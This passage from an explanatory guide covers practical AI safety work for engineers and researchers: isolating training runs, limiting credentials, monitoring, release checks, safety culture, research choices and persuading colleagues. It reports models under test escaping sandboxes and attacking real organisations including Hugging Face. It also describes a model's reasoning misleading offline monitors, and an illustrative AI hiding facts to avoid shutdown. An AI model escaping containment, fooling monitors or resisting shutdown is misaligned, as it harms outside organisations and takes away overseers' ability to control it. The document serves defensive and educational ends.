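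OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the same default to training. The company now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. Offline tests are less realistic because they can't fully show what a model would do with internet access, and some evaluations need a connection. In those cases, the team should name the person who approved the connection, set a date on which it closes, and have someone watching who can stop the run.

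### Credentials and permissions

Engineers in a hurry often give a test machine a credential (a password, key or token) that opens everything and never expires, so they don't have to request access again. Any model or intruder that gains control of the machine can do whatever the credential allows. It's safer to use a credential that opens only one system, expires when the job ends and stays outside the environment where the model runs code.

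Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access (permission that stays active between uses) to systems containing model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic that isn't specifically allowed. OpenAI made similar cuts to standing access after the Hugging Face attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

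People outside safety teams did much of this work. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old projects. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its safety goals need people from many departments.

### Logging

Engineers decide what a system records, who can change the record and whether anyone looks at it during a run. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished. Its first search found six bad runs among 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The only practical way to find events that rare is to monitor every run automatically.

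OpenAI recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test favors the system, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that attack.

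In September, an OpenAI model in training got onto the internet through a configuration fault. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and it has since built a central control that can halt research workloads within 35 seconds. OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

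A model's written reasoning can also mislead the monitors that rely on it. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the July incidents, they missed the worst one because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably. A team with a small budget should therefore start with simple rules about actions, such as an alert for any connection to an address that isn't on an approved list.

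### Release checks

Before a release, someone chooses the tests, the passing score, and what happens if the model fails. Teams under deadline pressure tend to choose the passing score after seeing the result. It is safer to write the score down before testing and to name a person who can delay the release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a demanding version of this, in which a company needs structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each document, and each manager to have a veto.

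Such checks miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's pre-release testing did not reveal behaviour as bad as that in the incidents, because it had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs of simulation and reality. Anthropic has now added one. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Any team can turn each real fault into a permanent test. The engineer from the previous section, who found three emergencies that her firm's medical chatbot had missed, could add those three conversations to the release check that week.

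### How a default becomes a habit

A better setting lasts only if people keep using it after the person who introduced it moves to another project. It helps to write the default down, name an owner for it, review near misses without assigning blame, and have managers reward people for reporting problems. Little research has tested these practices in AI companies, but other industries have studied some of them for decades.

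Written routines have the most direct evidence, and it is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a short checklist for operations. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. Urbach et al. (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had introduced surgical checklists and found no significant change in either. The first study had no control group, so it may have overstated the benefit. Some Ontario staff may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. In either case, the existence of a checklist is poor evidence of improved safety.

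Aviation shows one way to learn from near misses. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. Their company warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response. Pilots send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Flying has become much safer since then for many reasons, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reports.

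The failed tests of 2026 followed a similar pattern. One supplier's fault affected three companies, and Anthropic searched its own records only after a competitor publicly described a breach.

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) explains why blame matters. She surveyed staff in eight hospital units and compared their answers with the number of medication errors that investigators detected. Units with better-rated nurse managers had more detected errors. Edmondson concluded that nurses in these units were probably more willing to report mistakes, and a separate observer's interviews supported this. Eight units is a small sample, but the result suggests that a rise in reports after a team changes its rules may be a sign of success. A manager who responds to the rise by criticising the team will soon stop hearing about problems.

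These lessons carry over best to the routine parts of AI development. Checking a network connection before a test is much like checking equipment before an operation, because in both cases everyone agrees on the right answer. The lessons are less useful for judging whether a new model has dangerous tendencies. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so reports about it accumulate, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. OpenAI admits that new behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. But software teams can record every action and replay it against a new safeguard, which a hospital can't do with an operation.

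### Who acts in product teams

The closest research on AI workplaces concerns product managers, who decide what a software team builds. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. All of them used generative AI in their work or their products.

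Earlier studies had found that engineers and ethics specialists see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether to act on a concern. The product managers instead thought their job was to uphold standards set by people above them, and some assumed that other teams had already dealt with the risks. Engineers may therefore be waiting for product managers to act while the product managers wait for directors.

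About 80% of respondents had taken at least one of eight actions, most often protecting private data (47%). Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). The biggest obstacle was uncertainty about what responsible use involved, which 77% reported for themselves or their team. Pay and promotion were another obstacle. One interviewee said that promotions depended on shipping products, so a rule that stopped a release without showing how to proceed was a disaster.

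All eight actions were more common where leaders were committed to responsible AI, or where the company had principles or policies on it. Clear incentives were significantly linked to six of them. An individual can do the other two, protecting private data and being open about how a system works, with little effort and without permission.

The paper reports that having a policy made adversarial testing up to 14 times more likely, but this figure is an odds ratio. If 5% of people without a policy ran such tests, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean about 43% of people with one did, which is less than nine times the share. The survey also can't establish that policies cause testing, since a company that cares about safety may introduce both. Respondents described their own behaviour, probably somewhat favourably, and Google funded the work. Even so, the results suggest that an engineer can ask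 today where a dataset came from, but should get a senior manager's backing before proposing anything that delays releases.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the managers in charge of a training run are answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews include both. A team leader who can't set such rules can still encourage people to report near misses by thanking them publicly and mentioning the reports when recommending them for promotion.

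### A worked example

An engineer who maintains the evaluation system at a company selling AI coding assistants might read about the incidents of 2026 and wonder whether her own test machines can reach the internet. She could check the last 40 evaluation jobs and find that six had an open connection, though only two needed one.

She writes a one-page proposal to have every job test its own connections before it starts, and not start if it can reach anything outside an approved list. A team that needs the internet can get a 14-day exception from her. She will be responsible for the rule, and a colleague will take over when she is away. She describes the six jobs in the proposal without naming the people who set them up.

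Her manager worries about missed deadlines, so they agree that the check will only warn for the first two weeks. In that time it wrongly flags an internal server that several teams use, and she adds the server to the list. She also deliberately opens a connection to test that the check detects it. Then she turns on blocking for everyone.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Inspecting 40 past jobs | 3 |
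| Writing the proposal | 2 |
| Writing and testing the check | 8 |
| Half-hour meeting of six people | 3 |
| Two-week trial and corrections | 5 |
| Instructions and switching on blocking | 3 |
| Total | 24 |

After that, the rule takes about two hours a month, half for maintenance and half for four exceptions at 15 minutes each. The total for the first year is 48 hours. If investigating and repairing a breach would take the company 600 hours, the rule saves as much time as it takes if it lowers the chance of a breach by 8 percentage points in the first year and by 4 in each later year. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the damage to whoever the model attacks, which would probably be the greater harm.

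She sets a review for three months later. By then the check has stopped five jobs, four of them because of real mistakes. She presents the four at a team meeting, and the engineer responsible for one of them suggests changing the template that everyone copies, which removes the cause. If the check had stopped nothing, she would have deliberately opened another connection to test the check before deciding whether to keep it.

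### How defaults decay

Good rules most often stop working because people make exceptions to them. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) used official records and interviews to reconstruct how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttles' booster rockets as early as 1981. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers became more willing to accept such damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found little deliberate rule-breaking, because people believed they were following the rules at every step.

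One case can't show how often this happens, but NASA repeated the pattern. Insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80% of the flights for which investigators had images, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*.

Anthropic's filters against helping people build biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a gap like this begins as a deliberate exception, an expiry date forces someone to reconsider it. If nobody knows about the gap, a team has a better chance of finding it by regularly sending a harmless trigger through every route to the model and checking that the filter responds.

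People stop using a checklist carefully when nobody can fail it. A team can test its own checklist by occasionally planting a fault, such as a test machine with an open connection, and seeing whether the person who signs the form catches it. If that person signs anyway, a program should do the check instead. Long checklists get less careful attention, so whoever adds an item should look for one to remove.

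No one is clearly responsible for a rule when its owner is a group or someone who has left. The simplest remedy is to name one owner and a deputy in the same file as the rule, and to make the system stop safely if neither responds. If the owner reports a serious fault and managers decide to accept it, she should ask for the decision, the reason and a review date in writing. Taking the matter outside the company is a separate decision with legal risks, but a written record will help her whatever she decides.

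## Choosing, reviewing and publishing research

A release test protects the users of one company's product, but a published method can end up in the products of every company whose engineers read the paper, and its author can't take it back. So researchers who don't work on safety affect it mainly through the questions they choose and how they release their results. As reviewers, they also influence what other people publish.

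### Comparing projects by what they change

Work meant to make AI safer often also makes it more capable, as training on human ratings did for chatbots. The amount of capability it adds is called its capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that a more capable system may make fewer mistakes but can do more damage if it pursues the wrong goal or a criminal gets hold of it. They conclude that a researcher who reports a better safety score should also show that her method improves safety by more than ordinary progress in capability would have.

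They recommend two measurements. The researcher measures how much her method improves a specific safety score, such as the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector catches. She then measures its effect on some indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary images. If safety rises and capability stays the same, the balance has improved. If both rise, she needs to know how much of the safety gain comes from the extra capability, and she can estimate this from existing models:

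extra safety gain = rise in safety score − (usual rise in safety score per point of capability × rise in capability)

The test is for people who present their work as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't object to capabilities research as such, and they want safety and capabilities researchers to cooperate. A mainstream researcher can also use the test to choose between projects that interest her equally.

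### A robustness evaluation

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or someone is trying to fool it. A robustness evaluation doesn't itself make any model more capable. But other researchers will try to score well on it, so its designer should check whether they could do that simply by building a more capable model.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models also ranked higher on each of dozens of safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 ordinary language benchmarks. For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

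Two robustness tests for image models correlate with ordinary accuracy in opposite directions. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify, had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy. The other test uses projected gradient descent, an attack that alters an image slightly, step by step, until the model gets it wrong. Its correlation was −41.8%, so more accurate models tended to resist the attack less well. A researcher who wants to encourage progress that wouldn't happen anyway should build a test like the second, on which scores don't already rise with accuracy.

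The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of images. A model is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for the calibration error alone. A company could therefore improve its Brier score by making its model more accurate, even if the model's stated confidence was no more trustworthy than before.

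About half the benchmarks tracked general capability closely, which suggests that larger models will acquire the properties they measure without special effort, though those properties may still be important. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations change as models improve, so a researcher should recalculate them for current models. Dan Hendrycks is an author of both the test and this study, which makes the study weaker as independent support. However, its results were unfavourable to some of his own work, since ETHICS, a benchmark of moral knowledge that he helped to create, had a correlation of 82.2%.

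### Data-efficient training

Suppose a researcher's new training method raises accuracy from 70% to 78% using the same labelled images. Her safety score, which is accuracy on blurred and damaged images, rises from 40% to 48%. Among existing models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy usually comes with 0.9 points on damaged images, so she could expect 7.2 of those 8 points from the accuracy gain alone. Her extra safety gain is the remaining 0.8 points. Any other method that raised accuracy to 78% would probably have improved robustness almost as much.

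These numbers are invented, but real methods show the same pattern. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting hidden parts of it. This method improves several kinds of robustness as well as accuracy and data efficiency.

Some researchers object that the test relies on a false distinction, since data efficiency might also make it easier to teach a system what people want. Good examples of people's values are slow and expensive to collect. If models need huge numbers of them, a company in a hurry may use too few.

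Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of people already work on general capabilities, so safety researchers can study neglected problems and apply general advances as they arrive. This argument is convincing for a general training method, which companies have strong reasons to develop anyway, but less so for a narrow project on learning from human corrections if the researcher can show that her method beats an ordinary model of the same accuracy.

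*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level for safety research before newer ones replace them. Safety work may not speed up to match, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety work may be harder to accelerate than capabilities work because safety is harder to measure. Both arguments apply most strongly to methods that frontier companies are likely to adopt. If the researcher's method works only for small sets of medical images, she has little reason to worry about either.

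An online guide co-written by Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to whole fields. Work on anomaly detection, which looks for inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before, mostly starts with a finished model and doesn't change its abilities. Methods that protect image models from attack rarely improve ordinary accuracy, and some reduce it considerably. However, training text models on difficult examples written by people seems to make them more capable. According to the guide, interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had not yet helped anyone build better models. That could change if the research succeeds.

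### Critch's ranking of research areas

The comparison of safety and capability leaves out who will use a result and whether they would have paid for it anyway. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, put these questions first. He used "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks morally at least as serious as human extinction. He scored each of ten established areas on a ten-point scale and called the scores "entirely subjective". A high neglect score means he thought too few people worked on the area in 2020.

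| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Main reason for the helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | Helps institutions to check and trust each other's systems |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | Prepares ways to hold AI companies responsible |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | Society will need such methods to govern fast-moving AI |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | Gets technical researchers to think about society's values |
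| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | Makes researchers think about real people |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 | Could reduce harm to third parties, but mostly studies accidents |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of decision-makers) | 3 | 8 | Clarifies basic ideas, but people could misuse the results |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 4 | Mostly helps companies to deploy fleets of machines |
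| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 | Companies need it to sell products, so they will pay for it |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 | Mostly helps to sell products and advertising |

Critch thought computer scientists could help most by preparing for what the public and governments would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can dismiss a demand as technically impossible if the necessary methods are a decade away, but less easily once researchers have published them. This is why he ranked interpretability and accountability highest.

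Critch gave robustness a low score because he assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough. On that assumption, better robustness research brings the release forward without making the released product more reliable. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a model in which companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so some of the improvement reaches the public as greater reliability. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

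The answer probably depends on the kind of failure. A company has to fix faults that customers would see every day before it can sell a product, but it has much less reason to prepare for an event that may never happen while the product is on sale. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about rare, extreme events and proposes tests that put systems through unusual shocks and feedback loops. A robustness researcher who takes Critch's argument seriously could switch to studying these events without leaving the field.

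Christiano also objected to the low value that Critch placed on aligning a single system with its developers' wishes. He argued that better control over what an AI system is trying to do directly lowers the chance that it will do something nobody wants. Critch was more worried about what happens when many systems, each obedient to its own user, compete in a society that can no longer follow what they are doing. The break-ins of 2026, in which models under test attacked real organisations, are closer to Christiano's concern, but they don't settle which danger will be greater in the long run.

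Some of Critch's scores have held up better than others. He predicted that research on learning preferences would grow quickly without help from people worried about extinction, and the success of chatbots trained on human ratings suggests he was right. He also hoped that people concerned about existential safety would join fairness research and steer it towards risks to society as a whole. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the links among more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers still mostly kept to their own group. Another commenter doubted the more basic assumption that public demands on AI companies are usually good, noting that established companies often shape regulations to keep competitors out.

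His method is still more useful than his scores. A researcher can ask who would use her result first, and whether they would have paid someone else to produce it. She can combine this with Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, since industry may readily fund a project that has little effect on capability.

### Reviewing other people's work

Ordinary machine learning and safety research developed largely in separate institutions, and conference review is one of the few places where they have to meet the same standards. Reviewers who aren't safety specialists can usefully ask whether a paper's claimed safety improvement remains in comparison with an equally capable model. If the paper introduces a safety benchmark, they can ask how closely its scores follow general capability. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to report this correlation.

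They also warn that a paper can pass as safety research because of who wrote it, and that researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to attract grants. Reviewers should judge the experiment regardless of its label. But reviewers should not demand that every safety paper prevent a specific disaster. As Hendrycks and Mazeika note, accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, so a paper that makes a safety feature cheaper may be valuable even if no one can say which accident it will prevent.

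An area chair oversees the reviews for a group of papers and recommends which ones to accept. The chair may contribute most by protecting authors who disclose risks. If reviewers mark down a paper because its author described a possible misuse, other authors will learn to leave such descriptions out. The chair can tell reviewers to judge how well the author dealt with the danger, and can send serious cases to the conference's ethics reviewers.

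### What happened when a conference required impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS told all authors to include a broader impact statement covering the good and bad consequences of their work for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications.

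Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Words similar to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words similar to "negative" 3.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained any word similar to "limitation". Counting words is crude, because an author can describe a danger without using any of the counted words, but a closer reading of 300 statements supports the result. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found that some authors left out negative effects or said there were none. Bias was the most common topic, in 24% of the sample, followed by robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%).

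In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half spent less than one. Only 16% asked anyone outside for help. NeurIPS required a statement but set no standard for it, so authors had little to gain from doing more.

A thorough statement doesn't necessarily change the research. The longest one, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The paper also convinced much of the industry that larger models were worth building, so it probably advanced AI capabilities more than almost any other paper at the conference. The requirement got most authors, even those working on theory, to write something about consequences, but nobody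 has shown that it led them to choose different projects.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. Its questions included whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society.

Going into 2026, the main conferences had different rules on addressing ethics and social impact in papers. NeurIPS rejects papers without a completed checklist. The 2025 checklist asks about good and bad effects on society, and about safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but lets authors use a stock sentence saying that nothing needs special mention. ICLR encouraged but did not require an ethics statement for its 2026 conference. Organisers revise these rules from year to year, so it is worth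 checking the current call for papers.

All three sets of rules take very little thought to satisfy. A useful statement names a likely user, a specific harm and something that would reduce it. A statement such as "This detector fails on dark skin in poor light, so hospitals should test it on their own patients first" is better than a page on the dangers of AI.

### Staged release and advance notice

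Most of these rules apply when an author submits a paper, and the code may already be public by then. Staged release means publishing a result in steps and looking for misuse before each new step. An author might begin with a smaller model, or give the full version only to researchers whose identity and purpose she has checked.

The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied possible misuse, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text.

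By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It's unclear whether delaying the full model's release prevented misuse or the model was never very dangerous. The delay did give researchers time to work on detection, but it was hard to maintain, since two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model in August. Staged release works best when few others can reproduce the result, and researchers should decide how they would use a delay before proposing one.

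The practice of giving advance notice of a weakness comes from computer security. A researcher who finds one tells whoever can fix it, waits for an agreed period, often 90 days, and then publishes. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described an attack that recovered part of the internal workings of commercial language models through ordinary queries. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. Advance notice is less useful when nobody can fix the problem, as with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

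Some results call for a permanent limit on what to publish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says competitors could usefully share some research on testing for dangerous abilities, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. An author can often report a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, for example, without publishing the technique used to elicit the answers.

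### One paper from question to release

The researcher with the data-efficient method is planning her next paper. She could extend the method to large language models, or study whether image classifiers trained with it can detect when a photograph is unlike anything in their training data. Both interest her, but companies will probably pursue the first without her, and she can study the second on models that are already trained, so she chooses the second. The hours below are rough estimates.

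| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Compare two or three possible questions by likely users and effects | 4 |
| Choose a safety score and a capability score before any experiments | 2 |
| Measure both, and compare with an ordinary model of equal accuracy | 12 |
| Ask someone outside the group how they would misuse the result | 2 |
| Write about limits and possible harms | 3 |
| Decide what to release, to whom and when | 2 |
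| Check six months later how people are using it | 3 |
| Total | 28 |

If the paper takes 1,000 hours in all, this adds just under 3%. The comparison with an ordinary model takes longest, but reviewers would probably ask for something like it anyway. If she had found a weakness in someone else's product, she would need perhaps five more hours to write to the company and answer its questions. The waiting period could overlap with the paper's review.

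Her detector catches 72% of unfamiliar photographs, compared with 60% for the best earlier detector, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy stays at 78%. The colleague she asks, who works in hospital security, sees no obvious misuse but worries that a clinic might trust the detector too much. She states in the abstract that it misses 28% of unfamiliar photographs, and she releases the code in full because delaying it would not protect anyone.

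The check six months later is the easiest step to skip. Ren and colleagues describe a test of social bias that included a set of easier questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind and other developers reported scores on those questions as evidence of safety. If the researcher finds a company using her detector's results in a similar way, she can write to the company and add a correction to the code's download page.

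## Talking with colleagues about AI risk

Someone who wants a new release test or a different research question often needs colleagues to agree, and many won't share her worries. She can propose a check on internet connections without mentioning AI risk. But a colleague who understands what the check is for will probably defend it when she is away, and may notice hazards she would miss. Few people have studied how machine learning researchers react to arguments about AI risk, and the most detailed study is from 2022.

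### The interviews of 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's summary page, Gates chose 92 at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students.

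Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to do every human job, and if so when. Gates then presented two arguments, both about an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, which illustrates the alignment problem, the owners tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Engineers don't know how to express that instruction in mathematics, so the system pursues something slightly different, with dangerous results. In the second, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it avoids shutdown, perhaps by leaving awkward facts out of the memo its owners read before approving a plan. Researchers call this an instrumental incentive, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

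At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said such capable AI would arrive eventually. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 people said both. People were split in much the same way on the second argument. A colleague's first reaction is therefore a poor guide to what they will think half an hour later.

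These were common objections to the alignment argument, in the order that the summary page lists them:

1. Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of building AI.
2. People have conflicting goals too, and society copes. A large company doesn't want exactly what the public wants, but competitors and courts limit the damage.
3. Companies will test their systems and fix faults before release.
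4. Nobody will give a system an objective with this flaw.
5. Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Interviewees who rejected the second argument most often said that designers would avoid creating such an incentive, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen interviewees thought misuse by people was a bigger problem than misaligned AI, and eleven thought humanity faced worse dangers than AI.

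Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had done something new at work because of it. That is roughly one reported action for every six hours of conversation, which is a good use of time if the actions were useful. But these are self-reports with no comparison group, and the question about beliefs didn't ask in which direction they had changed. Interviewees who had not accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect, and some of them may have become less worried.

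Enthusiasm was a poor sign of later action. Of the 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or an incentive. Eleven of the 13 later answered a question about what they had done, and none reported doing anything new. This could easily be chance, since at a rate of 15%, nobody in a group of 11 would act about one time in six. Asking people at the end whether they had changed their mind about anything was more useful. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.49 between saying yes and reporting a lasting effect months later. Neither sympathy for the arguments nor a belief that very capable AI would come soon predicted who would be affected.

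### A test of reading material

Gates and Collin Burns then compared things a researcher might be asked to read or watch. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR went through the same eight pieces. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The combined ranking, from best to worst, was:

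1. *More Is Different for AI*, the opening posts of a series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt
2. A talk by Gates about the interviews
3. An essay by Sam Bowman, a language researcher, asking others in his field to engage with safety
4. *Frequent arguments about alignment* by John Schulman, then at OpenAI
5. *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook
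6. A talk on current alignment research by Paul Christiano
7. *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* by Ajeya Cotra
8. The first 37 minutes of a talk by Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power

Bowman's essay and Gates's talk received similar scores, as did Russell's and Schulman's pieces. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see experimental evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Several of the lowest-ranked pieces were favourites among people already committed to AI safety, which suggests that people who find an essay convincing are poor judges of whether a colleague will.

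The exact ranking is not very reliable. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, a gap that one reader calculated would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Everyone also saw the pieces in the same order and with the authors' names attached, so reputation may have influenced some of the scores.

A more basic problem, raised in the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, is that nobody asked participants whether a piece had changed their mind. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about human extinction, so researchers may have liked them because they contained little to dispute. The test is good evidence of what a colleague will finish reading without irritation, but weak evidence of what will persuade them.

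### The 2025 survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured opinions before and after a short reading. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. Academics made up 66% of respondents, industry staff 16% and AI safety researchers 9%. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111, so the safety group probably had about eight people.

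Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 47% knew a fair amount or more about the alignment problem, 23% about scalable oversight (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors), and 21% about instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation). Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

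Field found two clusters of belief among survey respondents. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstated the risks and expected to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to hold the first view. For instance, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight believed we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

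Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement goes further than his data. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample know the terms from their jobs. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. A well-read colleague can also accept that self-preservation is useful for many goals and still doubt that it would lead an AI to seize power.

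Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts: Russell's essay, an older warning about technology in general, a dramatic forecast of rapid AI progress, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Gates's interviewees reported more change after an hour of discussion. This fits the idea that dialogue works better than reading, but the two studies measured change too differently to establish it.

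### What may have changed by 2026

All three samples are small, and people who dislike the subject could decline to take part. Gates also skipped some questions with people who seemed sceptical or frustrated, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories without a systematic second check. None of the studies can show what share of engineers at frontier companies holds a given view, or whether a particular argument changes anyone's behaviour.

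The interviews are also old enough that Gates's example of an impressive system was GPT-3. Some interviewees said they would need to see these problems in existing systems before working on them. The break-ins of 2026 now provide a real case to show colleagues who ask for one. The problems Anthropic found in its own training environments also make it harder to believe that nobody would give a system a flawed objective.

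A sceptic can note, however, that open network connections caused several of the incidents, that the known damage was limited and that the companies improved their monitoring afterwards. Fewer researchers would probably now call the arguments science fiction, and more would say that ordinary engineering is dealing with the problem. This is a guess, though it fits the growing support for safety research in the AI Impacts surveys.

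### A procedure for the conversation

The steps below take about half an hour. Nobody has tested them together, but most have some support in the studies.

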